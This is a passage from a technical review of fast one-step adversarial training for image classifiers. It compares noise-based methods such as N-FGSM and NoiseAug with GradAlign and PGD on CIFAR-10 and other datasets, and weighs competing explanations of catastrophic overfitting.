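A smaller step gives a fairer comparison because it brings the clean accuracies closer together. With the same noise and no clipping, a step of 6/255 gave 85.03% clean and 44.44% robust accuracy, while a step of 8/255 gave 81.57% and 48.16%. Linear interpolation between these results gives a robust accuracy of about 45.5% at RS-FGSM's clean accuracy of 84.05%, slightly below RS-FGSM's robust accuracy of 46.08%. At this budget and noise level, removing the clipping seems to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, with no overall improvement. N-FGSM has a clearer advantage at larger budgets,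 where it avoids the collapse seen in RS-FGSM.

NoiseAug normally starts the attack at the noisy image itself. Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they started it at a random point within the budget around that image. At a budget of 8/255, the random start lowered robust accuracy from 48.43% to 46.36% and raised clean accuracy from 80.19% to 82.38%. At 16/255, robust accuracy fell from 28.31% to 25.84%, while clean accuracy rose from 58.96% to 66.25%.

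### Uniform and Gaussian noise

Zhang and colleagues also varied the type and strength of the noise. In their results below, the scale is the largest possible change for uniform noise and the standard deviation for Gaussian noise:

| Noise | Scale | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Robust, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
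| Uniform | ε | 81.04% | 48.26% | 66.88% | 20.85% |
| Uniform | 2ε | 80.23% | 48.41% | 62.51% | 28.16% |
| Uniform | 3ε | 79.15% | 48.22% | 60.13% | 27.56% |
| Gaussian | ε | 80.19% | 48.43% | 62.26% | 27.57% |
| Gaussian | 2ε | 77.89% | 48.07% | 58.95% | 28.31% |
| Gaussian | 3ε | 76.40% | 47.39% | 55.43% | 27.54% |

At 16/255, training with the weakest uniform noise gave robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 11.66 points, probably because only some runs collapsed. Doubling the noise reduced the standard deviation to 1.01 points.

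The spread of the noise matters, but whether it is uniform or Gaussian hardly does. Gaussian noise lowers clean accuracy more than uniform noise of the same scale, but it is also much stronger, because uniform noise between −ε and +ε has a standard deviation of only ε/√3, or 0.58ε. The closest match in the table to Gaussian noise of scale ε is uniform noise of scale 2ε, with a standard deviation of 1.15ε, and at 8/255 the two gave almost identical results. De Jorge and colleagues matched the standard deviations exactly and compared nine combinations of noise and step size. Robust accuracy with uniform and Gaussian noise differed by no more than 0.22 points in all nine, and both collapsed at the same setting.

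Too much noise lowers clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. At 16/255, tripling the Gaussian noise reduced clean accuracy from 62.26% to 55.43% and left robust accuracy unchanged. However, when De Jorge and colleagues trained separate networks on random and adversarial perturbations of comparable size, the random ones reduced clean accuracy much less.

### Larger budgets and the gap to PGD

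The advantage of N-FGSM over other one-step methods depends heavily on the budget. De Jorge and colleagues measured these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | FGSM | RS-FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.35% | 78.64% | 79.16% | 79.43% | 79.47% |
| 4/255 | 67.11% | 66.12% | 67.13% | 67.09% | 68.29% |
| 6/255 | 56.33% | 54.87% | 56.27% | 56.62% | 58.85% |
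| 8/255 | 0.00% | 46.08% | 48.14% | 48.12% | 51.33% |
| 10/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 40.75% | 41.56% | 45.02% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 34.51% | 36.43% | 39.93% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 26.64% | 27.67% | 32.22% |

De Jorge and colleagues write in their main text that RS-FGSM fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but in their appendix they report 46.08%, almost exactly what Wong and colleagues had reported. RS-FGSM did collapse at 8/255 on a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images in 100 classes.

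Plain FGSM did not collapse at perturbation sizes up to 6/255, and N-FGSM scored within 0.3 points of it. This fits the idea that noise helps by preventing collapse and adds little otherwise. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added noise to PGD training. For PGD-10 at 8/255, noise changed robust accuracy from 50.04% to 50.53%, which is less than the variation between runs. At 16/255, noise lowered it from 33.24% to 29.97%. But two-step PGD is unstable at 16/255, and noise raised its robust accuracy from 20.50% to 29.71%.

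N-FGSM did not match the robustness of PGD-10 training. The gap grew from almost nothing at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 3.2 points at 8/255 and 4.6 points at 16/255, with similar clean accuracy. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the gap reached 11.5 points at 12/255. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the space of possible perturbations grows quickly with the budget and that ten steps explore it more thoroughly than one. They describe PGD-10 as requiring ten times as much computation as N-FGSM, but this overstates the difference in total training time. Counting the weight update, PGD-10 needs 11 forward and backward passes per batch and N-FGSM needs two, a ratio of 5.5.

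N-FGSM and NoiseAug are so similar that the two papers can serve as a check on each other. Their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 compare as follows:

| Training | de Jorge and colleagues, 8/255 | Zhang and colleagues, 8/255 | de Jorge and colleagues, 16/255 | Zhang and colleagues, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM | 46.08% | 45.10% | 0.00% | not listed |
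| GradAlign | 48.14% | 46.90% | 26.64% | 26.88% |
| N-FGSM or NoiseAug | 48.12% | 48.26% (uniform), 48.43% (Gaussian) | 27.67% | 28.16% |
| PGD-10 | 51.33% | 50.04% | 32.22% | 33.24% |

The results for noise agree to within half a point. Those for GradAlign at 8/255 differ by 1.2 points, nearly as much as NoiseAug's lead over GradAlign in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. There is good evidence that noise matches GradAlign at 8/255 with much less computation, but only weak evidence that it does better.

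AutoAttack lowered all the scores but didn't change this pattern. At 8/255, de Jorge and colleagues measured 44.36% for N-FGSM and 44.11% for GradAlign. At 16/255, Zhang and colleagues measured 21.91% for NoiseAug and 20.56% for GradAlign. NoiseAug scored more than 6 points lower than it did under PGD-50-10, so PGD-50-10 overstates robustness at large budgets. Still, neither method fell close to zero, whereas a network that relied entirely on gradient masking probably would have.

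Noise also works together with other improvements to one-step training. GAT adds a penalty to the training loss and normally uses a version of RS-FGSM. At 12/255, GAT averaged 14.93% robust accuracy, with wide variation between runs. When de Jorge and colleagues applied its penalty to N-FGSM, robust accuracy rose to 38.71%, close to the 39.93% of PGD-10 training. At 8/255, where GAT did not collapse, the change raised robust accuracy only from 50.98% to 51.80%.

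### Longer training, other networks and larger images

Thirty epochs is a short run, and Li and colleagues had found that RS-FGSM could avoid catastrophic overfitting in a short run but collapse in a longer one. De Jorge and colleagues therefore also trained N-FGSM on the long schedule of Rice and colleagues. It never collapsed, but its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 48.48% to 36.56% by the end of training. Noise prevented catastrophic overfitting in this test but not robust overfitting. GradAlign followed almost the same course after de Jorge and colleagues strengthened its penalty to prevent collapse.

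The perturbation size at which FGSM collapses also depends on the network. On VGG-16, an older design without the shortcut connections of residual networks, plain FGSM still worked at 8/255, with 44.0% robust accuracy compared with 44.3% for N-FGSM. At 10/255, FGSM fell to 0.07%, while N-FGSM reached 38.25%. The default noise range of 2ε was usually sufficient, but de Jorge and colleagues had to double it for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

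Three seeds are too few to rule out occasional failures. A method that collapses in one run out of five would still succeed in all three runs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). N-FGSM's consistent results across many budgets make such a high failure rate unlikely in general, but they are weaker evidence about any single setting.

There is much less evidence from larger images. On ImageNet at 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 17.12% for N-FGSM, 16.49% for RS-FGSM and 0.08% for FGSM. Noise again prevented collapse, but the weaker, clipped noise of RS-FGSM was enough. N-FGSM's lead of 0.63 points over RS-FGSM is small, and the paper gives no standard deviations for it. At 2/255, FGSM did not collapse and slightly outperformed N-FGSM, by 38.21% to 38.07%.

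The methods in the ImageNet comparison also differed in more than noise. While debugging, de Jorge and colleagues came across a learning-rate schedule that improved N-FGSM, and they used it for the results at 4/255 and 6/255. They tried it with FGSM and RS-FGSM too and found no benefit. At 6/255, they also used a step of only 4/255 and less noise than the default for N-FGSM.

The CIFAR-10 settings may not suit larger images, because FGSM's advantage over random noise of the same size grows with the square root of the number of colour values. The factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, so noise is much weaker relative to the attack in the larger image. Experiments on 32 by 32 pixel images cannot show whether noise of twice the budget is still the right amount for larger ones, or whether the threshold for preventing collapse stays the same.

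### A learned noise layer

N-FGSM and NoiseAug add noise only during training. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier also added it at test time in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020). They began by adding noise before FGSM, as N-FGSM does with k = ε, two years before de Jorge and colleagues published N-FGSM.

Their second addition was a layer at the front of the network that adds Gaussian noise to the image. For each colour value x, the layer computes s = wx + b and sets the standard deviation of the noise to exp(s/2). The network learns w and b along with its other weights, so it can add more noise to some parts of an image than to others. On MNIST, it learned to add less noise in the centre, where the digits are.

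Schwinn and colleagues tested the networks with 50-step PGD and with SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the direction of increasing loss from the network's outputs. The budget was 0.03, or 7.65/255, for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing:

| Data | Training | Clean | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RS-FGSM | 75% | 52% | 58% |
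| CIFAR-10 | Noise before FGSM | 77% | 50% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | RS-FGSM and noise layer | 68% | 57% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise before FGSM and noise layer | 66% | 57% | 65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | RS-FGSM | 83% | 58% | 2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise before FGSM | 85% | 64% | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | RS-FGSM and noise layer | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise before FGSM and noise layer | 82% | 67% | 78% |

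On CIFAR-10, Schwinn and colleagues found that adding noise before the attack did not improve on RS-FGSM. But they kept the checkpoint with the lowest adversarial loss on validation images, which can hide a collapse later in training, so their design was poorly suited to detecting the main benefit seen in the 2022 experiments.

The Fashion-MNIST results are more worrying because, without the layer, both methods looked robust under PGD but had almost no robustness under the gradient-free attack. This is a clear case of gradient masking, and noise of up to ε did not prevent it. A PGD score alone is therefore not enough to show that noise has worked. The AutoAttack results for N-FGSM and NoiseAug are valuable because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, but they cover only CIFAR-10.

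With the layer, robust accuracy was high under both attacks, but randomness at test time can inflate such scores. An attacker may compute a perturbation for one random draw of the noise, and the network may then classify the image with a different draw. Schwinn and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over 100 draws to account for this. Accuracy barely fell after the first ten, so more draws would probably not have made the attack much stronger.

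Averaging does not show how much of the benefit comes from better training and how much from the noise at test time. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes attacks harder. Separating the two effects would require testing a network trained with the layer but run without it, which their results table does not include. The layer also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7 points with RS-FGSM and by 11 points with noise before FGSM.

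In a further experiment on the full CIFAR-10 training set, their method reached 59% robust accuracy, which they compared with 46% for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The 46% came from the earlier paper, which used a different network and a slightly larger budget (8/255 rather than 0.03). The 13-point difference therefore does not isolate the effect of the noise.

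## Explanations for the collapse of one-step training and why noise prevents it

Strong noise prevented collapse in most of the experiments above, but accuracy scores cannot show how. Researchers have therefore tracked other quantities during training, such as the direction and length of the gradient, the size of the perturbation and the movement of the weights. They do not agree on a single cause. Zhang and colleagues complained in 2022 that most proposed causes had served to justify some new method and did not fit the success of other methods. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) says that a systematic explanation is still missing.

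### Local linearity and gradient alignment

FGSM works best when the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They computed the gradient of the loss at an image x and at a noisy copy x + η, with η drawn uniformly from within the budget, and took the cosine of the angle between the two:

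gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ), where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Their lengths make no difference.

A ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 collapsed at around epoch 23. Within one epoch, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so a single step had been almost as damaging as many. Afterwards, the gradient at an image was nearly unrelated to the gradient a few pixel levels away, so a full step along it no longer produced an effective attack.

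Networks seem to start training in a state where FGSM works, then leave that state as training continues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a one-layer convolutional network with random initial weights has an alignment of at least 0.5 if it has enough filters and image patches. Their ResNet-18 started with an alignment of 0.85.

They also reproduced the collapse in a network with one layer and only four filters, small enough to inspect. During the collapse, one filter became an edge detector of a kind known to amplify pixel noise. Its output was below zero for most patches of an image, so the units behind it were inactive. A little noise activated nearly half of them. This sharply changed the gradient's direction, because the gradient passes only through active units. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse.

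Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find any such filter in deep networks, where the damage seems to be more spread out. Pan took the fifth of the weight tensors that had changed most in a collapsed ResNet-18 and restored their earlier values. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

### GradAlign as a test of the explanation

A fall in alignment during the collapse could be a cause or a symptom. GradAlign helps to tell these apart because it acts on alignment directly. It adds the penalty

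λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ]

to the FGSM training loss, where λ sets the strength. The penalty contains gradients with respect to the image, and the weight update needs the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights. The computer must therefore differentiate through a calculation that is itself a differentiation. This "double backpropagation" is why GradAlign is three to four times slower than plain FGSM training, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate.

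With the penalty, FGSM training did not collapse, even at a budget of 32/255 or in a run of 200 epochs. This is good evidence that one-step training needs high alignment to keep working. The penalty does not depend on the length of the gradient, so it cannot succeed just by making the loss flatter overall. It did not stop robust overfitting, which suggests that robust overfitting and the collapse have different causes.

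The results on ImageNet are less consistent. At budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw alignment fall gradually during plain FGSM training, without collapse. At 6/255, they found that RS-FGSM collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not collapse. De Jorge and colleagues later found the reverse at the same budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs with different seeds because doing so required too much computation, so chance or small differences in the training schedule may have determined which method failed.

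### The effect of noise on local linearity

If low alignment leads to collapse, noise should prevent collapse by keeping alignment high. Zhang and colleagues tracked alignment during FGSM training with four augmentations and found that noise raised it substantially. Cutout, Mixup and CutMix did not, and they also failed to prevent collapse.

This comparison proves little on its own, because low alignment is part of the collapse and will appear in any network that collapses, whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement in ordinary training without an attack, where no such collapse can occur. Alignment fell as training went on, noise kept it higher throughout, and the other three augmentations again made no difference. So noise raises alignment directly, and not only by preventing the collapse.

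Gradient alignment compares the gradients at an image and at a noisy copy, so a network trained on noisy copies might score well without being more linear in the direction of an attack. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss of trained networks over a plane with one axis along the FGSM perturbation and the other along a random one. The loss was close to linear for N-FGSM and GradAlign, and badly distorted for FGSM and RS-FGSM, both of which had collapsed. De Jorge and colleagues think that noise prevents such distortions if it is strong enough and not clipped.

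On the test images, they also measured the length of the gradient and the effective rank of the perturbations. The gradient's length grew by several orders of magnitude after the collapse in FGSM and RS-FGSM training but stayed small in N-FGSM and PGD-10 training. To measure effective rank, they collected each image's perturbations from several epochs and counted how many independent directions accounted for 90% of their variation. A low count means that the attack keeps finding similar perturbations from one epoch to the next.

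Before any collapse, the effective rank was highest for N-FGSM, probably because of the noise itself, and higher for PGD-10 than for FGSM and RS-FGSM. After FGSM and RS-FGSM collapsed, their ranks rose well above those of the other two methods, and their perturbations became inconsistent and hard to interpret when plotted. These measurements show that N-FGSM training behaves like PGD training, but both measurements compare healthy networks with collapsed ones, so they mostly describe the result of the collapse.

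### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) also gives a mathematical reason to expect noise to smooth a network. It shows that adding a little noise to the inputs has the same effect as penalizing the network's sensitivity to them.

Take a network with one output y, a target t and the squared error ½(y − t)². Add noise ξ whose entries have an average of zero, a variance of σ² and no correlation with each other. A Taylor expansion of the output to second order gives

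y(x + ξ) ≈ y + Σᵢ ξᵢ yᵢ′ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢ ξⱼ yᵢⱼ″

where yᵢ′ and yᵢⱼ″ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the input values. Substituting this into the error and averaging over the noise removes every term with a single ξᵢ, because the average of ξᵢ is zero. The average of ξᵢξⱼ is also zero unless i = j, when it is σ². To order σ², that leaves

average error ≈ ½(y − t)² + ½σ² Σᵢ (yᵢ′)² + ½σ² (y − t) Σᵢ yᵢᵢ″

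The last term is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop showed that it can be dropped. The network that minimises the average error gives, for each input, the average of the targets for that input, with a correction of order σ². The average of y − t is then also of order σ², which makes the last term of order σ⁴ and negligible for small noise. Training with noise therefore finds the same network as training without noise on

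½(y − t)² + ½σ² Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²

The added term grows with the square of the slope, so it heavily penalizes a network whose output changes steeply with its input. For outputs trained with a cross-entropy loss, Bishop obtained a similar term with each squared slope divided by y(1 − y), which penalizes steepness more where the network is confident.

This fits the gradient measurements well. If a collapse makes the slopes a hundred times steeper, the penalty rises ten-thousandfold, as long as the approximation holds. De Jorge and colleagues mention this line of work to support their view that noise smooths the loss.

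But the result does not fully explain N-FGSM. It holds only for small noise, and at a budget of 8/255, N-FGSM's noise has a standard deviation of 9.2 levels per colour value, more than the attack's 8 levels. N-FGSM also never trains on noise alone, since it attacks every noisy image before the weight update. Finally, penalising slope is different from penalising curvature. A steep but perfectly straight loss has an alignment of 1 and would satisfy GradAlign, while Bishop's penalty would push it to be flatter.

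### Whether noise works by shrinking the perturbation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave a simpler explanation of why RS-FGSM works. FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, and the error of that approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. A random start followed by clipping shortens the average perturbation, which makes the approximation more accurate.

A network does not need to see perturbation values between −ε and +ε during training to become robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion modified PGD-10 training so that every pixel changed by exactly +ε or −ε, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD-10 training. This rules out Wong and colleagues' suggestion that the random start helps by exposing the network to perturbations throughout the budget.

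They then shortened the step of plain FGSM from 8/255 to 7/255, which gives perturbations of about the same average length as those of RS-FGSM, but without randomness. With early stopping, the shorter step raised FGSM's robust accuracy from 36.35% to 45.35%, about as much as a random start did at this budget (45.60% for RS-FGSM).

The size of the perturbation can be worked out for a single pixel, assuming that the noise is independent of the sign of the gradient. For RS-FGSM, suppose the gradient sign is positive. The noise lies between −ε and +ε, the step adds 1.25ε, and clipping cuts off anything above +ε. If the noise is above −0.25ε, which has a probability of 0.625, the pixel ends at exactly ε. Otherwise it ends between 0.25ε and ε, where the average squared change is 0.4375ε². The overall average is

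0.625 · ε² + 0.375 · 0.4375ε² ≈ 0.79ε²

This is less than FGSM's ε², while N-FGSM averages 7ε²/3. De Jorge and colleagues derived the same three values and checked them by simulation.

N-FGSM's perturbations are therefore much larger than FGSM's, yet it avoids the collapse. De Jorge et al. and Zhang et al. both concluded that noise must do something other than shrink the perturbation.

A defender of the original explanation could object that total size is the wrong measure for N-FGSM. The straight-line approximation starts at the noisy image, where the algorithm computes the gradient, and only has to cover the distance from there to the final image. The noise itself adds nothing to that distance. The table therefore gives both measures, along with the lowest budget at which training collapsed in de Jorge and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments:

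| Method | Mean squared change from the clean image | Mean squared change from the noisy image | Lowest budget with collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε² | ε² | 8/255 |
| RS-FGSM | 0.79ε² | 0.91ε² | 10/255 |
| N-FGSM | 2.33ε² | ε² | none up to 16/255 |

The explanation still fails despite this objection. N-FGSM's step, measured from the noisy image, is exactly as long as FGSM's, so the straight-line approximation must hold over the same distance. If it works for N-FGSM at 16/255 and fails for FGSM at 8/255, the reason must be a difference between the networks that the two methods produce. A shorter step can delay collapse, as the experiment with 7/255 showed, but strong noise must also change the shape of the loss.

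### Step sizes based on the similarity of noise and gradient

Because the noise and the attack are independent, they partly cancel each other out. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, measured how much this weakens attacks on a network trained to be robust. FGSM succeeded on 48.48% of images. With a random start and clipping, it succeeded on 45.10% with a step of 10/255 and 42.36% with a step of 8/255. The average change per pixel with the 10/255 step was 6.875 levels, exactly what the single-pixel calculation gives (0.625 × 8 + 0.375 × 5), which supports the assumption that the noise and the gradient sign are independent.

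Their method, ATSS, tries to compensate for the cancellation. It adds noise of up to ε to the image, computes the sign of the gradient there, and scores how similar the noise and the sign are. If the noise already points along the gradient, the step is shorter, and if it points the other way, the step is longer:

step = (1 − β · s) · α₀

Here s is the similarity score, α₀ is a standard step of 10/255, and β = 0.04 sets the weight of the similarity score. The score combines the cosine with the Euclidean distance, each standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. There is no clipping, so with β = 0 the method matches N-FGSM with k = ε and α = 10/255. *SORA* (2026), a later paper on one-step training, classes adaptive step sizes and noise as separate families of remedies.

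The ablations indicate that the noise, not the similarity rule, prevents the collapse in ATSS. Without the similarity rule (β = 0), Zhao and colleagues still measured 46.56% accuracy under PGD-10. Adding the rule raised this to 48.53%, but they give no standard deviations for the difference. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell to 0.70% when they made the step size depend more strongly on similarity (β = 0.20), and to 0.01% when they used a standard step of 12/255. The second result is consistent with de Jorge and colleagues' finding that noise of up to ε cannot prevent collapse with a step that long.

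The two failures may have the same explanation. An image has thousands of colour values, so the cosine between independent noise and a gradient sign is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or about 0.02, on CIFAR-10. Standardising turns these tiny differences into large ones. If the standardising is done across the images in a batch, the two parts of the score nearly coincide and s has a standard deviation of about 2. With β = 0.04, the steps vary by about 0.8 levels around the standard 10. With β = 0.20, they vary by about 4 levels, and around 30% of images get a step of more than 12 levels.

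### Abnormal adversarial examples

An attack is supposed to raise the loss. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, noticed that during one-step training, it sometimes lowers it. They call a training image an abnormal adversarial example if

L(x + η + δ) < L(x + η)

where η is the random start and δ is the gradient step. To second order, the step changes the loss by

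α Σᵢ |gᵢ| + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient at x + η and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is never negative. The loss can fall only if it curves downwards so strongly that the second term outweighs the first, which means that the step has gone over a peak and down the other side. To this order, every abnormal example is a place where the straight-line approximation has failed badly, so counting them is another way to measure non-linearity.

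Lin and colleagues counted abnormal examples during RS-FGSM training at 16/255, which collapsed in epoch 9. A few appeared before the collapse, and the loss was visibly more curved around them than around normal examples. Their number rose 19-fold in epoch 9 and peaked in epoch 10 at about 66 times the earlier level. In batch-by-batch measurements, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 batches, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

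They propose a vicious circle in which a slightly distorted network produces a few abnormal examples, and training on these distorts it further, so it produces more. To test this, they removed abnormal examples from training, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Abnormal examples therefore speed up the collapse, but something else must start it, since the network became distorted even without training on them.

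Lin and colleagues got better results with a second intervention, which kept the abnormal examples and added a penalty. The penalty grows with these examples' share of the batch, how much the attack lowers their loss, and any excess change in the network's outputs compared with normal examples. This prevented the collapse with almost no extra computation, because it reuses outputs the training step already needs. Like GradAlign, the penalty discourages the curvature itself, whereas removing the examples only stops the curvature from affecting the training loss.

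The doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) presents this work alongside two other accounts. According to the first, the network learns "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let it resist the training attack without becoming robust, and small changes to the weights during training disrupt these shortcuts. According to the second, catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting and ordinary overfitting all involve excessive memorisation of particular training patterns.

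### Weight drift

Pan looked at the weights instead of the images. While training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, Pan saved the current weights and a running average of the weights every 100 batches. After each batch, the average moved 0.05% of the way towards the current weights, so it reflected roughly the last 2,000 batches.

In the 100 batches that spanned the collapse, the two sets behaved very differently:

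| Measurement | Current weights, before | Current weights, after | Averaged weights, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | not listed |

Clean accuracy improved while robustness disappeared, so nothing in an ordinary training log would have looked wrong. Pan took 12 saved pairs of averaged and current weights, six from before the collapse and six from after. For each pair, Pan followed the straight path from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the training attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% along the paths to collapsed weights.

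From this, Pan concludes that the collapsed network has drifted along a direction in which the training loss is nearly flat, rather than found a better solution. Training therefore does almost nothing to bring the weights back. The average resists the drift because it changes slowly.

The collapse was less abrupt than it looks in a chart with one point per epoch. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before robustness fell. Images also failed in a consistent order, starting with those the network had classified correctly by the smallest margin. Of the images that were robust at first, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image did.

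### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the averaged weights stay robust while the current weights drift, training can recover by going back to the average. Pan's rule measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the rule replaces the current weights with the average.

The threshold came from earlier runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never dipped more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse it dipped at least 9.6 points. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, a threshold of 8 points triggered the reset early enough for training to recover. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, after the average had also deteriorated, and the run collapsed.

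Pan combined the rule with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without the rule, but none of four collapsed with it, and only one of those needed a reset. In a control experiment, Pan ignored the accuracy measurements and reset the weights at a fixed epoch. This rescued the same run almost as well, so the benefit comes from the averaged weights, and the measurements serve only to time their use.

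The rule has several limits:

- It cannot rescue plain FGSM training, where the average drifts away too. Without a cap on resets, the rule fired 68 times in 100 epochs.
- It cannot react to a collapse that the held-out images do not reveal. One run still had 59% accuracy under PGD-10 on those images at the end of training, but only 26% under PGD-50 on the test set.
- Four runs without a collapse are weak evidence of reliability. Pan calculates that the true failure rate could be as high as 53%.

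### Which accounts are compatible

Local linearity and abnormal adversarial examples both measure the curvature of the loss around an image, and penalties based on either one prevent collapse. Weight drift is consistent with this, because as the weights move in the way Pan describes, the one-step attack loses its direction, as it would if the loss became more curved. The attack direction deteriorated hundreds of batches before robustness fell, which supports a causal role for this change. The claim about perturbation size is compatible with the other explanations only in a limited form. A shorter step delays the point at which curvature makes the attack fail, but this cannot be how N-FGSM works.

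Explanations disagree about what drives the network towards collapse. In Pan's account, the weights drift at random because the training loss is flat. In the accounts based on shortcuts and on abnormal examples, the training process pushes the network towards collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* also attributes collapse to the training process. It compares the one-step perturbation to the trigger of a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. This idea resembles label leaking, in which the network infers the label from the perturbation.

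The two views differ on what should happen to the training loss. If the network gains something by collapsing, the loss under the one-step attack should fall. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw accuracy under FGSM double during a collapse, which would normally mean a much lower loss, whereas Pan found the loss almost unchanged. Part of the difference may come from Pan's use of label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully confident in the correct class. At the strength Pan used, even a perfect classifier's loss cannot fall below roughly 1.5, while random guessing gives 2.3, so a large improvement produces only a modest relative change. Pan also acknowledges that in plain FGSM training, the method used for these measurements, the drift has a persistent direction that shifts the average. This suggests that something is pushing the drift, so randomness is at best an incomplete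 explanation for plain FGSM.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) presents the loss of features shared by several classes as an underlying mechanism of the collapse. A robust network relies partly on these features, and a score for this sharing fell sharply when one-step training collapsed. But the measurements compare the network before and after the collapse, so the loss could equally be a result of it.

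The evidence on noise itself is weaker than the evidence on curvature. Penalising curvature prevents collapse. Noise also prevents collapse, and it reduces curvature even in ordinary training, so it probably works by reducing curvature. It could also work in another way, such as by making the perturbation harder to recognise as a trigger. If Pan is right about the flat path, noise might also help by making the training loss rise along it. Repeating the path measurement on networks trained with N-FGSM would test this. A more direct test would add strong noise while holding gradient alignment at the level of plain FGSM training, to see whether the collapse returns. None of these studies ran either experiment.

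## Experiments with masking, mixing and cropping

If other augmentations also prevented catastrophic overfitting, they and noise might all work through something they share, such as a greater variety of training images. If only noise prevented it, the cause would have to be specific to noise.

Researchers have tested several alternatives in one-step training. Cutout deletes one block of the image, whereas pixel masking sets individually chosen pixels across the whole image to zero. Mixup blends two images, and CutMix pastes part of one into another.

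### Cutout, Mixup and CutMix with FGSM

Zhang and colleagues compared noise with three content augmentations, which change what the image shows, in FGSM training at a budget of 16/255:

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.5% | 6.82% ± 9.64 |
| Cutout | 15.41% | 0.085% ± 0.12 |
| Mixup | 18.81% | 0% |
| CutMix | 15.46% | 0% |
| Noise | 62.51% | 28.16% ± 1.01 |

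They concluded that content augmentation does not prevent the collapse, and therefore that noise does not work by supplying more training images.

The clean accuracies weaken this conclusion. Random guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, so the first four networks had hardly learned to classify anything and had almost no robustness to lose. Catastrophic overfitting normally leaves clean accuracy much higher. Elsewhere in the paper, plain FGSM training at this budget ended with 73.76% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The paper does not explain why the baseline did so much worse here. The noise row repeats the main results exactly, so its runs may have used different settings from the others.

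The baseline also varied widely. Its mean and standard deviation are what two runs would give if one ended at 0% and the other at about 13.6%. The comparison shows that Cutout, Mixup and CutMix did not rescue training runs that were already failing, which is weak evidence about runs that are otherwise learning well. The three augmentations also did not improve local linearity in the measurements described earlier, which is better support for the same conclusion.

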